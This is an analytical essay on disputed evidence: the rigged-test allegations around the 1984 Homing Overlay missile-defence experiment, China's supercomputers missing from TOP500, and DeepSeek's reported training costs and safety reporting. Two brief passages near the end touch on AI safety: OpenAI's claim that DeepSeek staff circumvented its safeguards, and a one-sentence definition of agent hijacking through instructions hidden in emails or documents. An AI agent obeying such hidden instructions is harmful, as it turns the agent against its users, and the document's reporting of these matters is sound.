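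The committee recommended that future review panels be "broadly representative" and warned against choosing members from one school, whether hard or soft. The estimates of 1960 show that including both sides does not guarantee accuracy. The Air Force argued for a higher estimate of Soviet missiles and the Army and Navy for a lower one, but the true number was below every forecast. The committee also asked the agencies to point out in each new estimate any finding that showed an earlier one to be false. Under that rule, a reader in 1984 would have learned that the Soviet Union had built fewer than half of the Backfires Team B had predicted, though the claim that Moscow sought world domination could not be checked by counting.

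## The 1984 missile-defence test and the plan to deceive the Soviet Union

On 10 June 1984 the US Army launched a Minuteman missile with a dummy warhead from California and fired an interceptor at it from the Marshall Islands. *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993) gave their closing speed as 15,000 miles per hour and the height of the collision as 100 miles. The Pentagon announced a successful interception, the first in which an interceptor had destroyed a warhead by collision alone. In 1993 four former officials claimed that the Army had rigged the test as part of a plan to deceive Moscow. Investigators for Congress found that the Army had planned to fake a hit in two earlier tests, but that the hit in June 1984 was real.

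### Hitting a bullet with a bullet

Until the 1980s American interceptors carried nuclear warheads. According to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article by an Army historical office, the nuclear explosion made up for poor aim. In 1976 the Army began planning the Homing Overlay Experiment to find out whether an interceptor without a nuclear warhead could locate a target with its own infrared sensor, track it and steer into it. Spencer, Walter and colleagues later investigated the experiment for the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. Their report, *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), notes that the target was meant to represent a Soviet re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere.

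Once above the atmosphere, the interceptor separated from its booster rocket, and its sensor and guidance computer locked on to the target. *Success in U.S. missile tests*, a press report of the time, described a sensor that could detect the heat of a human body against a cold background from more than 1,600 kilometres away. At the closing speed of the June test, the interceptor and target would close that distance in about four minutes.

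The first three attempts failed, as the Army's chief of information, Major General Lyle Barker, acknowledged when the Pentagon announced the fourth. By then the experiment had become far more important politically than it had been in 1976. In March 1983 President Reagan had proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which doubters called "Star Wars". His administration presented the June hit as the first proof that such a shield was feasible. This greatly overstated the result, because the Army had hit one dummy warhead on a flight it had arranged itself, while Reagan wanted to protect the whole country from a Soviet attack.

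### Four officials and a radio beacon

The *New York Times* published the accusation in August 1993, and the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* summarized it the same day. Four unnamed Reagan administration officials said that the SDI project had rigged the fourth test and faked other data, as part of a programme to feed the Soviet Union "half-truths and lies". They claimed that the deception had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. They said the false information had also reached Congress and helped persuade it to spend more on missile defence.

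One of the four, a Pentagon scientist, said the target carried a radio beacon and the interceptor carried a receiver, so the interceptor could follow the signal instead of searching for heat. He said the Army did this because, after three failures, another miss would have cost the project hundreds of millions of dollars in congressional funding. Sums of that size were at stake, since the *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1984* (U.S. Army Center of Military History, 1995) records $153 million that year for just one of the Army's missile-defence programmes.

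William Inglis, the test's civilian director, replied by confirming that the missiles carried beacons but said these only allowed ground crews to track them safely. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* collected other objections. Frank Gaffney, a former defence official, said that the interceptor had no receiver and that the beacon's signals were too weak and of the wrong type to guide it. Daniel Graham, the retired general who had served on Team B, pointed out that an interceptor built to follow heat would need a different guidance system to follow radio signals. The new system would have had to work perfectly on its first flight, and many engineers at Lockheed, the contractor, would have had to join in the fraud.

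John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, a long-standing critic of SDI, thought that a small group of engineers could have fitted the beacons with few others knowing. That answers Graham's point about numbers but not the one about the guidance system. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary at the time of the test, made a broader denial, which has held up less well. He first declined to confirm or deny the officials' allegation that he had approved a deception programme, then called the idea of one "quite absurd". Aviation Week (1993) reported that Army officials strenuously denied rigging the test but conceded that others could have misconstrued some of what they did.

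### The explosive charge that the Army never needed

Les Aspin, the defence secretary in 1993, ordered an inquiry, and Senator David Pryor asked GAO for another. GAO reported in July 1994 that the Defense Department had a plan to make near misses look like hits. The Army put explosives on the target so that it would blow up even if the interceptor flew past. Officials hoped to change Soviet views of American missile defences, influence arms-control talks and affect Soviet spending on countermeasures, according to *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), a news-agency account of the findings in European Stars and Stripes.

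A staged hit would have been fabrication, like Khrushchev's claims about mass-produced missiles. Readers can correct for selective framing by learning the missing context, but that would not have helped here because the event itself would have been false. Soviet analysts could have known everything about the sensor, the target and the three failures and still drawn the wrong conclusion from the explosion.

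The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes. The interceptors missed by so much that blowing up the target would have exposed the deception. The Defense Department dropped the plan before the third test. The news-agency account implies that the plan covered all three failures and ended only in 1984, but according to GAO's own summary it covered only the first two.

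The investigators rejected the accusation about the fourth test. Some deception hardware had remained on the target, but the test data indicated that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed it. Records also showed that the interceptor's infrared sensor, not a beacon, had guided the interceptor. These findings are stronger than either the anonymous accusation or the denials because they rely on flight measurements as well as the word of the people involved.

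The four insiders' story was wrong on its main point, but most of its elements were real. The deception plan and the beacons existed, and officials did help the fourth test to succeed. In a secret programme where each participant knew only part of the story, someone who knew of all three could easily have mistaken them for parts of a single fraud. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that the insiders invented everything.

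### A target that was easier to see

The Army helped the sensor in the fourth test by making the target more visible in infrared. GAO considered this reasonable because the Army was unsure how well the sensor would perform. If the sensor never finds the target, engineers learn little about whether a new guidance system can steer into it.

The effect could still have been large. The infrared a sensor receives from a small, distant object falls with the square of the distance, so if the target gives off twice as much, the sensor can detect it from about 1.4 times as far away. If the sensor would have found the original target at 1,000 miles, four minutes before impact, it would find the brighter one at about 1,400 miles, giving the interceptor more than five and a half minutes to correct its course.

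The June test showed that an interceptor could home in on a warhead and hit it, which had been the main technical doubt. It did not show that the interceptor could find a warhead as faint as one the Soviet Union might build, although the target was supposed to represent a Soviet warhead. It also did not show how often the interceptor would succeed. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one hit in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, and even that range assumes the four tests were identical.

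Pryor told the *New York Times* that he still believed the enhancements were part of a pattern of deception. GAO's investigators regarded them as secretive but not deceptive. The dispute is partly about what counts as deception, since both sides accepted that the Army had made the target easier to detect and had not disclosed it.

### What Congress was not told

The Defense Department never told Congress about the deception plan, and it did not report the brighter target either. GAO nevertheless concluded that the Army and the department had not misrepresented the experiment's performance. This is right in a narrow sense, because the Pentagon said that the interceptor had hit a re-entry vehicle, which was true. The Pentagon had also admitted the three failures, which it would have played down if it had been set on making the programme look good.

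An engineer could treat the test as a success for the guidance system and plan a harder one. But a member of Congress deciding whether to pay for a national shield needed to know about the target's enhancement to judge what the hit showed. Without that information, a legislator would naturally have assumed that the interceptor had found something resembling a Soviet warhead unaided. The hit was real, but leaving out the enhancement encouraged that assumption, so the public account came close to selective framing, whether or not anyone intended it.

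Flight data can show what destroyed the target, but the records could not settle why officials kept quiet about how they had prepared it. They may have wanted to hide the sensor's limits from Moscow or to protect their budget in Washington, and silence would have served both purposes. GAO found no evidence that the department had deceived Congress about the technology's feasibility, but that does not prove that nobody meant to. GAO's investigators also asked only about the Homing Overlay Experiment, so they did not resolve the accusing officials' wider charge that the SDI project had faked other data.

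The effect on Moscow is just as uncertain. The Army never managed to stage a fake hit, but the real hit may have frightened Soviet leaders into spending more. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reported asking a senior Russian politician, Vladimir Lukin, what part American security policy and SDI had played in the Soviet Union's demise. Lukin replied that the Americans had hastened the catastrophe by about five years. This is one man's opinion, relayed by a defender of the policy, and it concerns much more than one test.

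Officials could also mislead Congress about missile defence without planning to deceive a rival. In *Strategic Defense Initiative*, GAO examined seven other flight tests, five of which the SDI organization had called successes and two failures, and concluded that it had inaccurately described some results of four of them. In one, the Army wrongly claimed to have shown that a shroud effectively protected the window of the interceptor's sensor, though it accurately reported that the window's cooling system had worked. After a 1997 test, an engineer dismissed by the contractor TRW alleged that the company had faked its work. GAO found no fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, but criticized the contractors for imprecise, favourable language.

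### One explosion, two audiences

The deception plan was aimed at Soviet observers, but the Pentagon could not have announced a false hit to them alone. If the interceptor in the first or second test had passed close enough for the explosion to look convincing, officials could have announced a hit and either let Congress believe it or secretly told selected members that it was false. They never told Congress about the plan, so members would probably have voted on the next budget believing that a failed test had succeeded. One military officer told the *New York Times* that the deception programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" but that others had used it improperly. However, a staged hit could have misled Congress even if the programme had been used as designed.

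Congress, which was paying for the programme, might have been easier to fool than Moscow. Weinberger argued that there was no point in deceiving the Soviet Union, because it could read most of the American test data. If he was right, Soviet analysts could have compared the explosion with the signals from the two vehicles and perhaps noticed that the vehicles had not collided. Most legislators had only the Pentagon's account.

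By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI, and some members of Congress feared that this spending had been based on a faulty test. The 1984 test helped Reagan defend the project against growing scepticism, but nobody can say how much of the money depended on it, since he had announced SDI more than a year earlier. Paul Stares of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought that some supporters never expected the shield to work and valued it for the funding, or as leverage over Moscow. A British source formerly associated with the project told Usborne that Britain had been "privately annoyed but publicly supportive".

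The plan also damaged the credibility of the real hit. Suppose outsiders think that an interceptor hits its target one time in four, and that officials would disguise one miss in three as a hit. In twelve tests they would expect three real hits and three false ones, so they should think any reported hit is as likely to be false as real. *SDI* (1993), an article in *Arms Control Today*, treated the rigging of the 1984 test as established eight months before GAO reported. Pryor had warned Aspin that, if the allegations were true, neither Congress nor the public would trust the department's test results again.

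## China's supercomputers and the TOP500 list

From about 2021, Chinese computing centres ran supercomputers that were probably among the fastest in the world but left them off the TOP500, the best-known ranking of such machines. The ranking therefore probably understated China's computing power, but newspapers still treated it as a comparison of countries.

A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem. *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications* (2019) lists national prestige and military uses, such as simulating nuclear explosions, among the reasons governments pay for the largest ones. A high TOP500 ranking can therefore please one government and alarm another.

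### What a LINPACK score measures

The TOP500 began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and now comes out every June and November. Entry is voluntary. Owners run the LINPACK benchmark on their own machines and send in the result. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) reports that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycott the list.

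In LINPACK, a machine solves a large dense system of linear equations, with *n* equations, *n* unknowns and almost no zero coefficients. This takes about ⅔*n*³ arithmetic operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. LineShine, in Shenzhen, currently leads the list. For LineShine's run, Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, gives *n* as 37,647,359 in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), and the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood gives the running time as 16,181 seconds. That makes 3.56 × 10²² operations at 2.198 exaflops, which matches the published score. The match shows only that the figures are consistent, but Dongarra has also inspected the machine.

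LINPACK suits supercomputers unusually well because the processor can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. In many scientific simulations, each point depends only on its neighbours, so most coefficients in the equations are zero and the processor does little with each number before fetching another. LineShine's processor can perform about 60 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, but its fastest memory can deliver only about half a trillion such numbers in that time, so the processor must perform about 120 operations on each one to run at full speed.

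The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) tests this harder kind of work. On HPCG, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), or 1 per cent of its LINPACK score. Sunway TaihuLight, an earlier Chinese leader, managed 93 petaflops on LINPACK and 0.371 on HPCG, according to Dongarra. A third benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets the machine use less precise arithmetic, as AI training does. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives these scores for June 2026, in petaflops:

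| Machine | Country | LINPACK | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2,198 | 22.0 | 7,920 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1,809 | 17.4 | 16,700 |
| Frontier | United States | 1,353 | 14.1 | 11,400 |
| Aurora | United States | 1,012 | 5.6 | 11,600 |
| Fugaku | Japan | 442 | 16.0 | 2,000 |

LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG. El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine on HPL-MxP. All these scores may be right, and which machine is better depends on the task.

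### From first place to no entry

China first led the list in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A, which scored 2.57 petaflops. Tianhe-2 took first place in June 2013 with 33.9 petaflops and kept it for six lists. Both machines relied on American processors. In 2015 the US Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, saying it believed China used the Tianhe machines for work on nuclear explosives. TaihuLight, built with Chinese processors, took first place in June 2016 and held it until the end of 2017.

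China also entered more machines than any other country, peaking at 228 of the 500 in November 2019, when the United States had 117. Many were ordinary commercial clusters at internet and telecoms companies, so the total depended on how willing Chinese firms were to run LINPACK as well as on how much scientific computing they did.

The United States widened its restrictions in June 2019, when the Commerce Department put Sugon, a leading Chinese supercomputer maker, and four other organisations on its Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell to organisations on the list. In April 2021 the department added seven more, including the national supercomputing centres in Shenzhen and Wuxi. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) said these seven helped to build supercomputers for China's military, its weapons programmes or both.

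Chinese owners gradually stopped entering their machines in the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says the fastest ones disappeared from the list around 2021, whereas Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says China stopped in 2023. The earlier date may refer to the flagship machines and the later one to Chinese entries in general. Newer machines then pushed older Chinese ones off the bottom of the list, and the number of Chinese systems fell from 63 in November 2024 to 46 in June 2025. Anyone who took these totals as a measure of computing power would have concluded that China was in steep decline.

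### Estimating the machines nobody entered

Scientists continued to publish work done on the missing machines. Many of them were competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for high-performance computing. Entrants typically state how fast their program ran, how much of the machine it used and what fraction of the theoretical peak it reached. Outsiders learned from such papers about Sunway OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, and about Tianhe-3. A Chinese team won the prize in 2021 for simulating a quantum circuit on OceanLight.

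*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate the Sunway machine's rank. The machine has 102,400 nodes, each with a theoretical peak of 13.824 teraflops, for a total of 1.42 exaflops. TaihuLight reached 74 per cent of its peak on LINPACK. At the same rate, the new machine would score about 1.05 exaflops. Fugaku led the list throughout 2021 with 442 petaflops, so China probably had a machine more than twice as fast as the official leader. In June 2022, the TOP500 recorded the American machine Frontier as the first in the world to pass one exaflop.

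LineShine later provided a check on this method. In April 2026, two months before LineShine joined the list, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described training a model of the forces between atoms on two exascale machines. One had 12.4 million Arm processor cores, and Lockwood identifies it as LineShine. The program ran on it at 1,200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, 24.41 per cent of the theoretical peak, so the peak was about 4.92 exaflops. If the machine is half as fast on 64-bit numbers, a common ratio, its 64-bit peak would be 2.46 exaflops. The June list gave 2.74 exaflops for 13.8 million cores, and the two figures agree per core to within about 1 per cent.

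Even so, the April paper was not enough to predict that LineShine would take first place. The five machines that Dongarra compares have LINPACK scores between 65 and 81 per cent of their peak. At those percentages, LineShine would have scored between 1.6 and 2.0 exaflops, a range that includes El Capitan's score of 1.81.

The second machine in the paper has about 45,000 graphics-type processors. It ran the program at 1,048 petaflops, 35.52 per cent of its peak, which implies a peak of 2.95 exaflops on 32-bit numbers. Its speed on 64-bit numbers, which LINPACK requires, is harder to infer because the ratio of 64-bit to 32-bit speed varies between designs. No such Chinese machine has appeared on the list.

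Outsiders have also used less formal evidence. Lockwood counted 184 frames of computing equipment in a network diagram that LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, showed at a conference. At 128 nodes per frame, the machine would have 23,552 nodes. The core count in the TOP500 entry corresponds to 22,680 nodes, about 4 per cent fewer, perhaps because the LINPACK run did not use the whole machine.

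These methods work only when a machine's owners let scientists use it and publish the results. A computer reserved for weapons research might never appear in the literature, so the estimates are a minimum for what China has.

### Sanctions, secrecy or loss of interest

The best-supported explanation is that Chinese officials wanted to avoid provoking Washington. According to Tom's Hardware, Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to enter their machines, and that the aim was to escape American attention. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the timing of the Sugon sanctions in 2019. That year, *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications* mentioned a report that the company had planned to demonstrate a world-class machine at a conference but held back. The response to LineShine's appearance on the list in 2026 also suggests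 that the fear was reasonable. Techstrong IT quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, who called for stronger controls on processors for the Chinese market and described their absence as "a loophole".

However, staying off the list could not hide the machines from specialists, since American officials could read the same papers as everyone else. The Commerce Department also justified its 2021 sanctions on the grounds of military use, without reference to any ranking. Staying off the list could still keep the machines out of the headlines and so reduce the pressure on politicians to act, which may have been enough. Such silence would conceal strength, which disclosure theory allows for.

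Secrecy about the technology is a weaker explanation by itself. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* points out that LineShine's designers have not disclosed who made its chips or by what process, yet they could still enter the machine in the list. Chinese scientists had also published the number of nodes and the processor speeds of unlisted machines. Officials may still have wanted to protect the chip manufacturer, but mainly because Washington could sanction it.

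Chinese centres may also have decided that the list was no longer worth the effort. The Illinois centre's absence shows that an institution can reach that view without having sanctions to fear. But the response to LineShine's success suggests that Chinese institutions still valued first place. Lu went to Hamburg to receive the award, and Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026) publicised it. Addison Snell, head of the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the surprise was that China had submitted the result and sought recognition for it. Also, if researchers had simply lost interest, no one would have needed to forbid them to enter.

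LineShine's designers told Dongarra that they had built it without government funding and were therefore free to enter it in the TOP500. If so, the ban may have applied only to publicly funded machines. Outsiders cannot easily verify the claim, and the machine is housed in a national supercomputing centre. The centre had been under American sanctions since 2021, so it had less to lose than an organisation still hoping to avoid them. Because the machine used domestic components, Washington also had fewer supplies to cut off.

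### First, fourth and seventh in 2026

LineShine entered the list in first place in June 2026 and was still first in the edition of 16 November. The top ten did not change, and TOP500 (2026) noted that "No other big system from China was reported". At least one smaller Chinese system was new, a China Telecom machine with processors from Hygon, a chipmaker linked to Sugon. According to the Russian outlet ServerNews, Hygon's chips had last appeared on the list in November 2018 (*Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом*, 2026).

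China ranks first, fourth or seventh in the 2026 results, depending on the measure. Its LineShine machine is the fastest on LINPACK and HPCG, but came fourth on HPL-MxP in June. By number of systems, China had fallen to seventh in November, with 18 against 163 for the United States. Those 18 systems are 3.6 per cent of the list, but LineShine alone supplies 11 per cent of the list's combined LINPACK performance.

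China's state news agency reported most of this fairly. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gave both of LineShine's first places and the unflattering count of systems. It did not mention HPL-MxP, the result most relevant to AI, which Western coverage tended to stress. Tom's Hardware described LINPACK as a benchmark that Western laboratories were "no longer chasing with their fastest machines", although American machines had led the LINPACK ranking from 2022 until LineShine arrived. Fox Business' *Computer wars heat up as Chinese supercomputer tops all US machines* credited LineShine with more than 13 million processors. It has about 45,000, each with 304 cores. This looks like an honest mistake, but makes the machine sound far larger than it is.

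Careful reporters had long qualified the rankings. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) called Germany's JUPITER the first "certified" exascale system outside the United States, and added that China was known to have several that it did not enter. The statement would have been false without the word "certified". An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) described the list as "sometimes viewed as a measure of a nation's technological prowess", and readers who view it that way are unlikely to account for machines that were never submitted.

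The United States also has a lot of unlisted computing power. Five American companies owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to a TOP500 statement quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Microsoft has entered one large cluster, Eagle, which ranks seventh, but most new AI hardware is never listed. The analyst Jack Poller told Techstrong IT that several AI companies probably have clusters faster than LineShine. He doubted that any of them would take one out of service to run a benchmark such as LINPACK, which took four and a half hours on LineShine.

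## DeepSeek's training cost and what Chinese developers and institutes report

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model named V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 and trained to reason step by step. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. This figure covered a single training run, but within weeks journalists and politicians were treating it as the price of rivalling the best American laboratories.

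### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates training cost by multiplying the hours the chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the United States banned exports of its more powerful chips. Each trillion tokens of text took this cluster 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Two much shorter stages trained the model to handle long documents and to answer users well.

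| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Immediately after giving the total, DeepSeek's researchers warn that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see whether that part helps. The total also leaves out salaries, data purchases and the cost of running the finished model for users.

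Outsiders can check the reported chip-hours fairly well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The reported hours therefore imply about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a sixth of the H800's theoretical peak for the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, judged the reported hours to be "if anything high" for such a model.

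*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to V3 and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's reported amount of training text, which Epoch AI considers normal for a model of this size. The hours are therefore credible, but the dollar figure depends on the rental price. At $4 an hour, the same run would cost $11 million.

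### From one training run to the price of a rival

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training V3 had been public for a month when American stocks lost about $1 trillion in value on 27 January 2025. By then, accounts of what the figure covered had begun to change. Quartz gave it as the cost of both developing and training V3. Futurism attached it to R1, which it described as a match for the West's best models. An academic article, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would put those models at about $280 million each. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek appeared to have shattered the belief that AI requires many billions of dollars.

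President Trump hoped that American companies could reach the same result without "spending billions and billions", according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). He was comparing the cost of one training run with the investment plans of an industry, which pay for data centres, staff, research and serving many models to many users. Only days earlier, he had announced a privately funded $500 billion programme of AI infrastructure (Meyer, 2025). He did express doubt about the claim, adding that "nobody really knows" whether it was true, The Daily Wire reported.

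On the day of the crash, Fortune (2025) quoted Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, who called the $6 million figure for R1 wildly misleading and pointed to DeepSeek's own list of excluded costs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later called the claim exaggerated. He runs a competitor, but anyone could check his objection against DeepSeek's text.

The best-known alternative figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. It estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy, with another $944 million in operating costs. This is not the cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek and High-Flyer share the chips and use them for financial trading, research and serving users as well as training. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, the stronger model that the H800 replaced in China. In a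 year, 20,000 chips can supply 175 million chip-hours. V3's final run used 1.6 per cent of that, so its $5.6 million cost is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate for the whole fleet.

A fair comparison needs an American model whose developer counted in the same way. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which comes to $4.2 million at $2 an hour. An American laboratory's final run can therefore also look very cheap. The comparison does not show that OpenAI is more efficient than DeepSeek, because gpt-oss is smaller than V3 and came out months later.

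DeepSeek did promote its result. The report's abstract gives the chip-hours as the requirement for V3's "full training", a phrase that a hurried reader could easily misunderstand. But the report states the exclusions next to the dollar figure, and nobody has shown that the figure is false. The result was sound, though it also suited DeepSeek, and most of the misleading framing came from people who repeated the number without the exclusions.

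### Another $294,000 for R1

The same misunderstanding recurred in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported running 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, and about 80 hours to train R1. Creating training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 per chip-hour.

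This sum excludes the cost of V3 and of preparatory experiments on a smaller model. V3's figure likewise excludes the cost of training an R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also gave the cost of a single training stage, putting the reinforcement learning for its M1 model at $530,000.

The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said that DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000, though the article also gave the cost of V3, about $6 million. A Reuters report carried by CTV News gave R1's $294,000 figure alongside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost his company "much more" than $100 million. The R1 figure excludes that stage of training. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted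 this exclusion and added that outside estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

### Restricted chips and copied answers

In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. It said the company appeared to use tens of thousands of chips that the United States restricts from export to China. The committee relied on an estimate from SemiAnalysis, which it reported as 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100.

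Having most of these chips would not show that DeepSeek broke the law. Chinese companies could buy A100s until October 2022 and H800s until autumn 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the rules that came next. The committee itself recommended extending the controls to the H20. The H100s are harder to explain, since the United States banned their export to China in 2022. However, SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to these chips, not that it owned them, and described the fleet as partly spread across different locations.

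American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s bought after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. As reported, these were competing claims from two interested parties, the government that enforces the controls and the company that sells the chips. The committee also cited Singapore's charges against three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips, though these were not convictions. DeepSeek acknowledged in September that it owned A100s and had used them to prepare for R1.

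Proof of chip smuggling would change what outsiders think of DeepSeek's resources and conduct, but not the $5.6 million calculation for V3. That figure is based on the length of the final run and excludes earlier research, for which DeepSeek would have had more chips.

The committee's other main accusation about R1's origins was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The committee thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied the abilities of American models this way, in breach of the developers' terms of service. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had circumvented its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models. The committee printed OpenAI's conclusions without the account records behind them, and OpenAI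 competes with DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-written text, and this could explain a resemblance in phrasing. As Scientific American reported it, their denial did not cover using OpenAI's models for grading or filtering, so it was narrower than the accusation. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek describes using its own V3 to judge some answers and rewrite others.

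Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed its method could work without them. The replications do not establish whether DeepSeek used the examples, and outsiders cannot settle the question because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

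The committee's summary went further than its published evidence by describing the American technology as stolen, although distillation and smuggling may both have happened. It opened with an unnamed American executive's estimate that the US lead in AI was close to three months rather than eighteen, which is thin support for so large a revision. The committee then recommended wider export controls and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models.

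### What developers report and leave out

DeepSeek published some unfavourable results. The R1 paper gives scores for both R1 and OpenAI's o1 on ten benchmarks, and R1 led on five and trailed on five. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 30 per cent against o1's 47. DeepSeek disclosed a weakness in the comparison. Its researchers had difficulty reaching o1 from mainland China, so they used OpenAI's published scores instead of running both models themselves. They also warned that their filters could miss paraphrased test questions in the training data, so R1 might have seen versions of some older benchmarks.

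Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose more. The January version of the paper gave no training cost, and DeepSeek added details about its data and the model's safety in response to referees. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, told Science News that the company had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*).

Chinese developers differ considerably in what they report about safety. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) compared four families of Chinese open-weight models. They found that DeepSeek's peer-reviewed R1 paper came with a 12-page safety report and that Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 included a section on safety evaluations. For Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, they mentioned only detailed benchmark results.

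Z.ai was still reporting selectively when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It called the model the strongest open-source one on standard coding benchmarks and ranked its ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, from the American developer Anthropic. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai reported no results on cyber capability, safeguards against misuse, or agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take control of an AI agent.

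CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics. It disputed the coding comparison because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Z.ai based its claim on standard benchmarks and similar token use, so both results may be accurate.

The omissions are harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether Z.ai ran the missing tests. At least one of the missing results might have helped Z.ai, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 is probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. Z.ai may simply have published what its customers and investors wanted to know. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth $65 billion, about 600 times its 2025 revenue.

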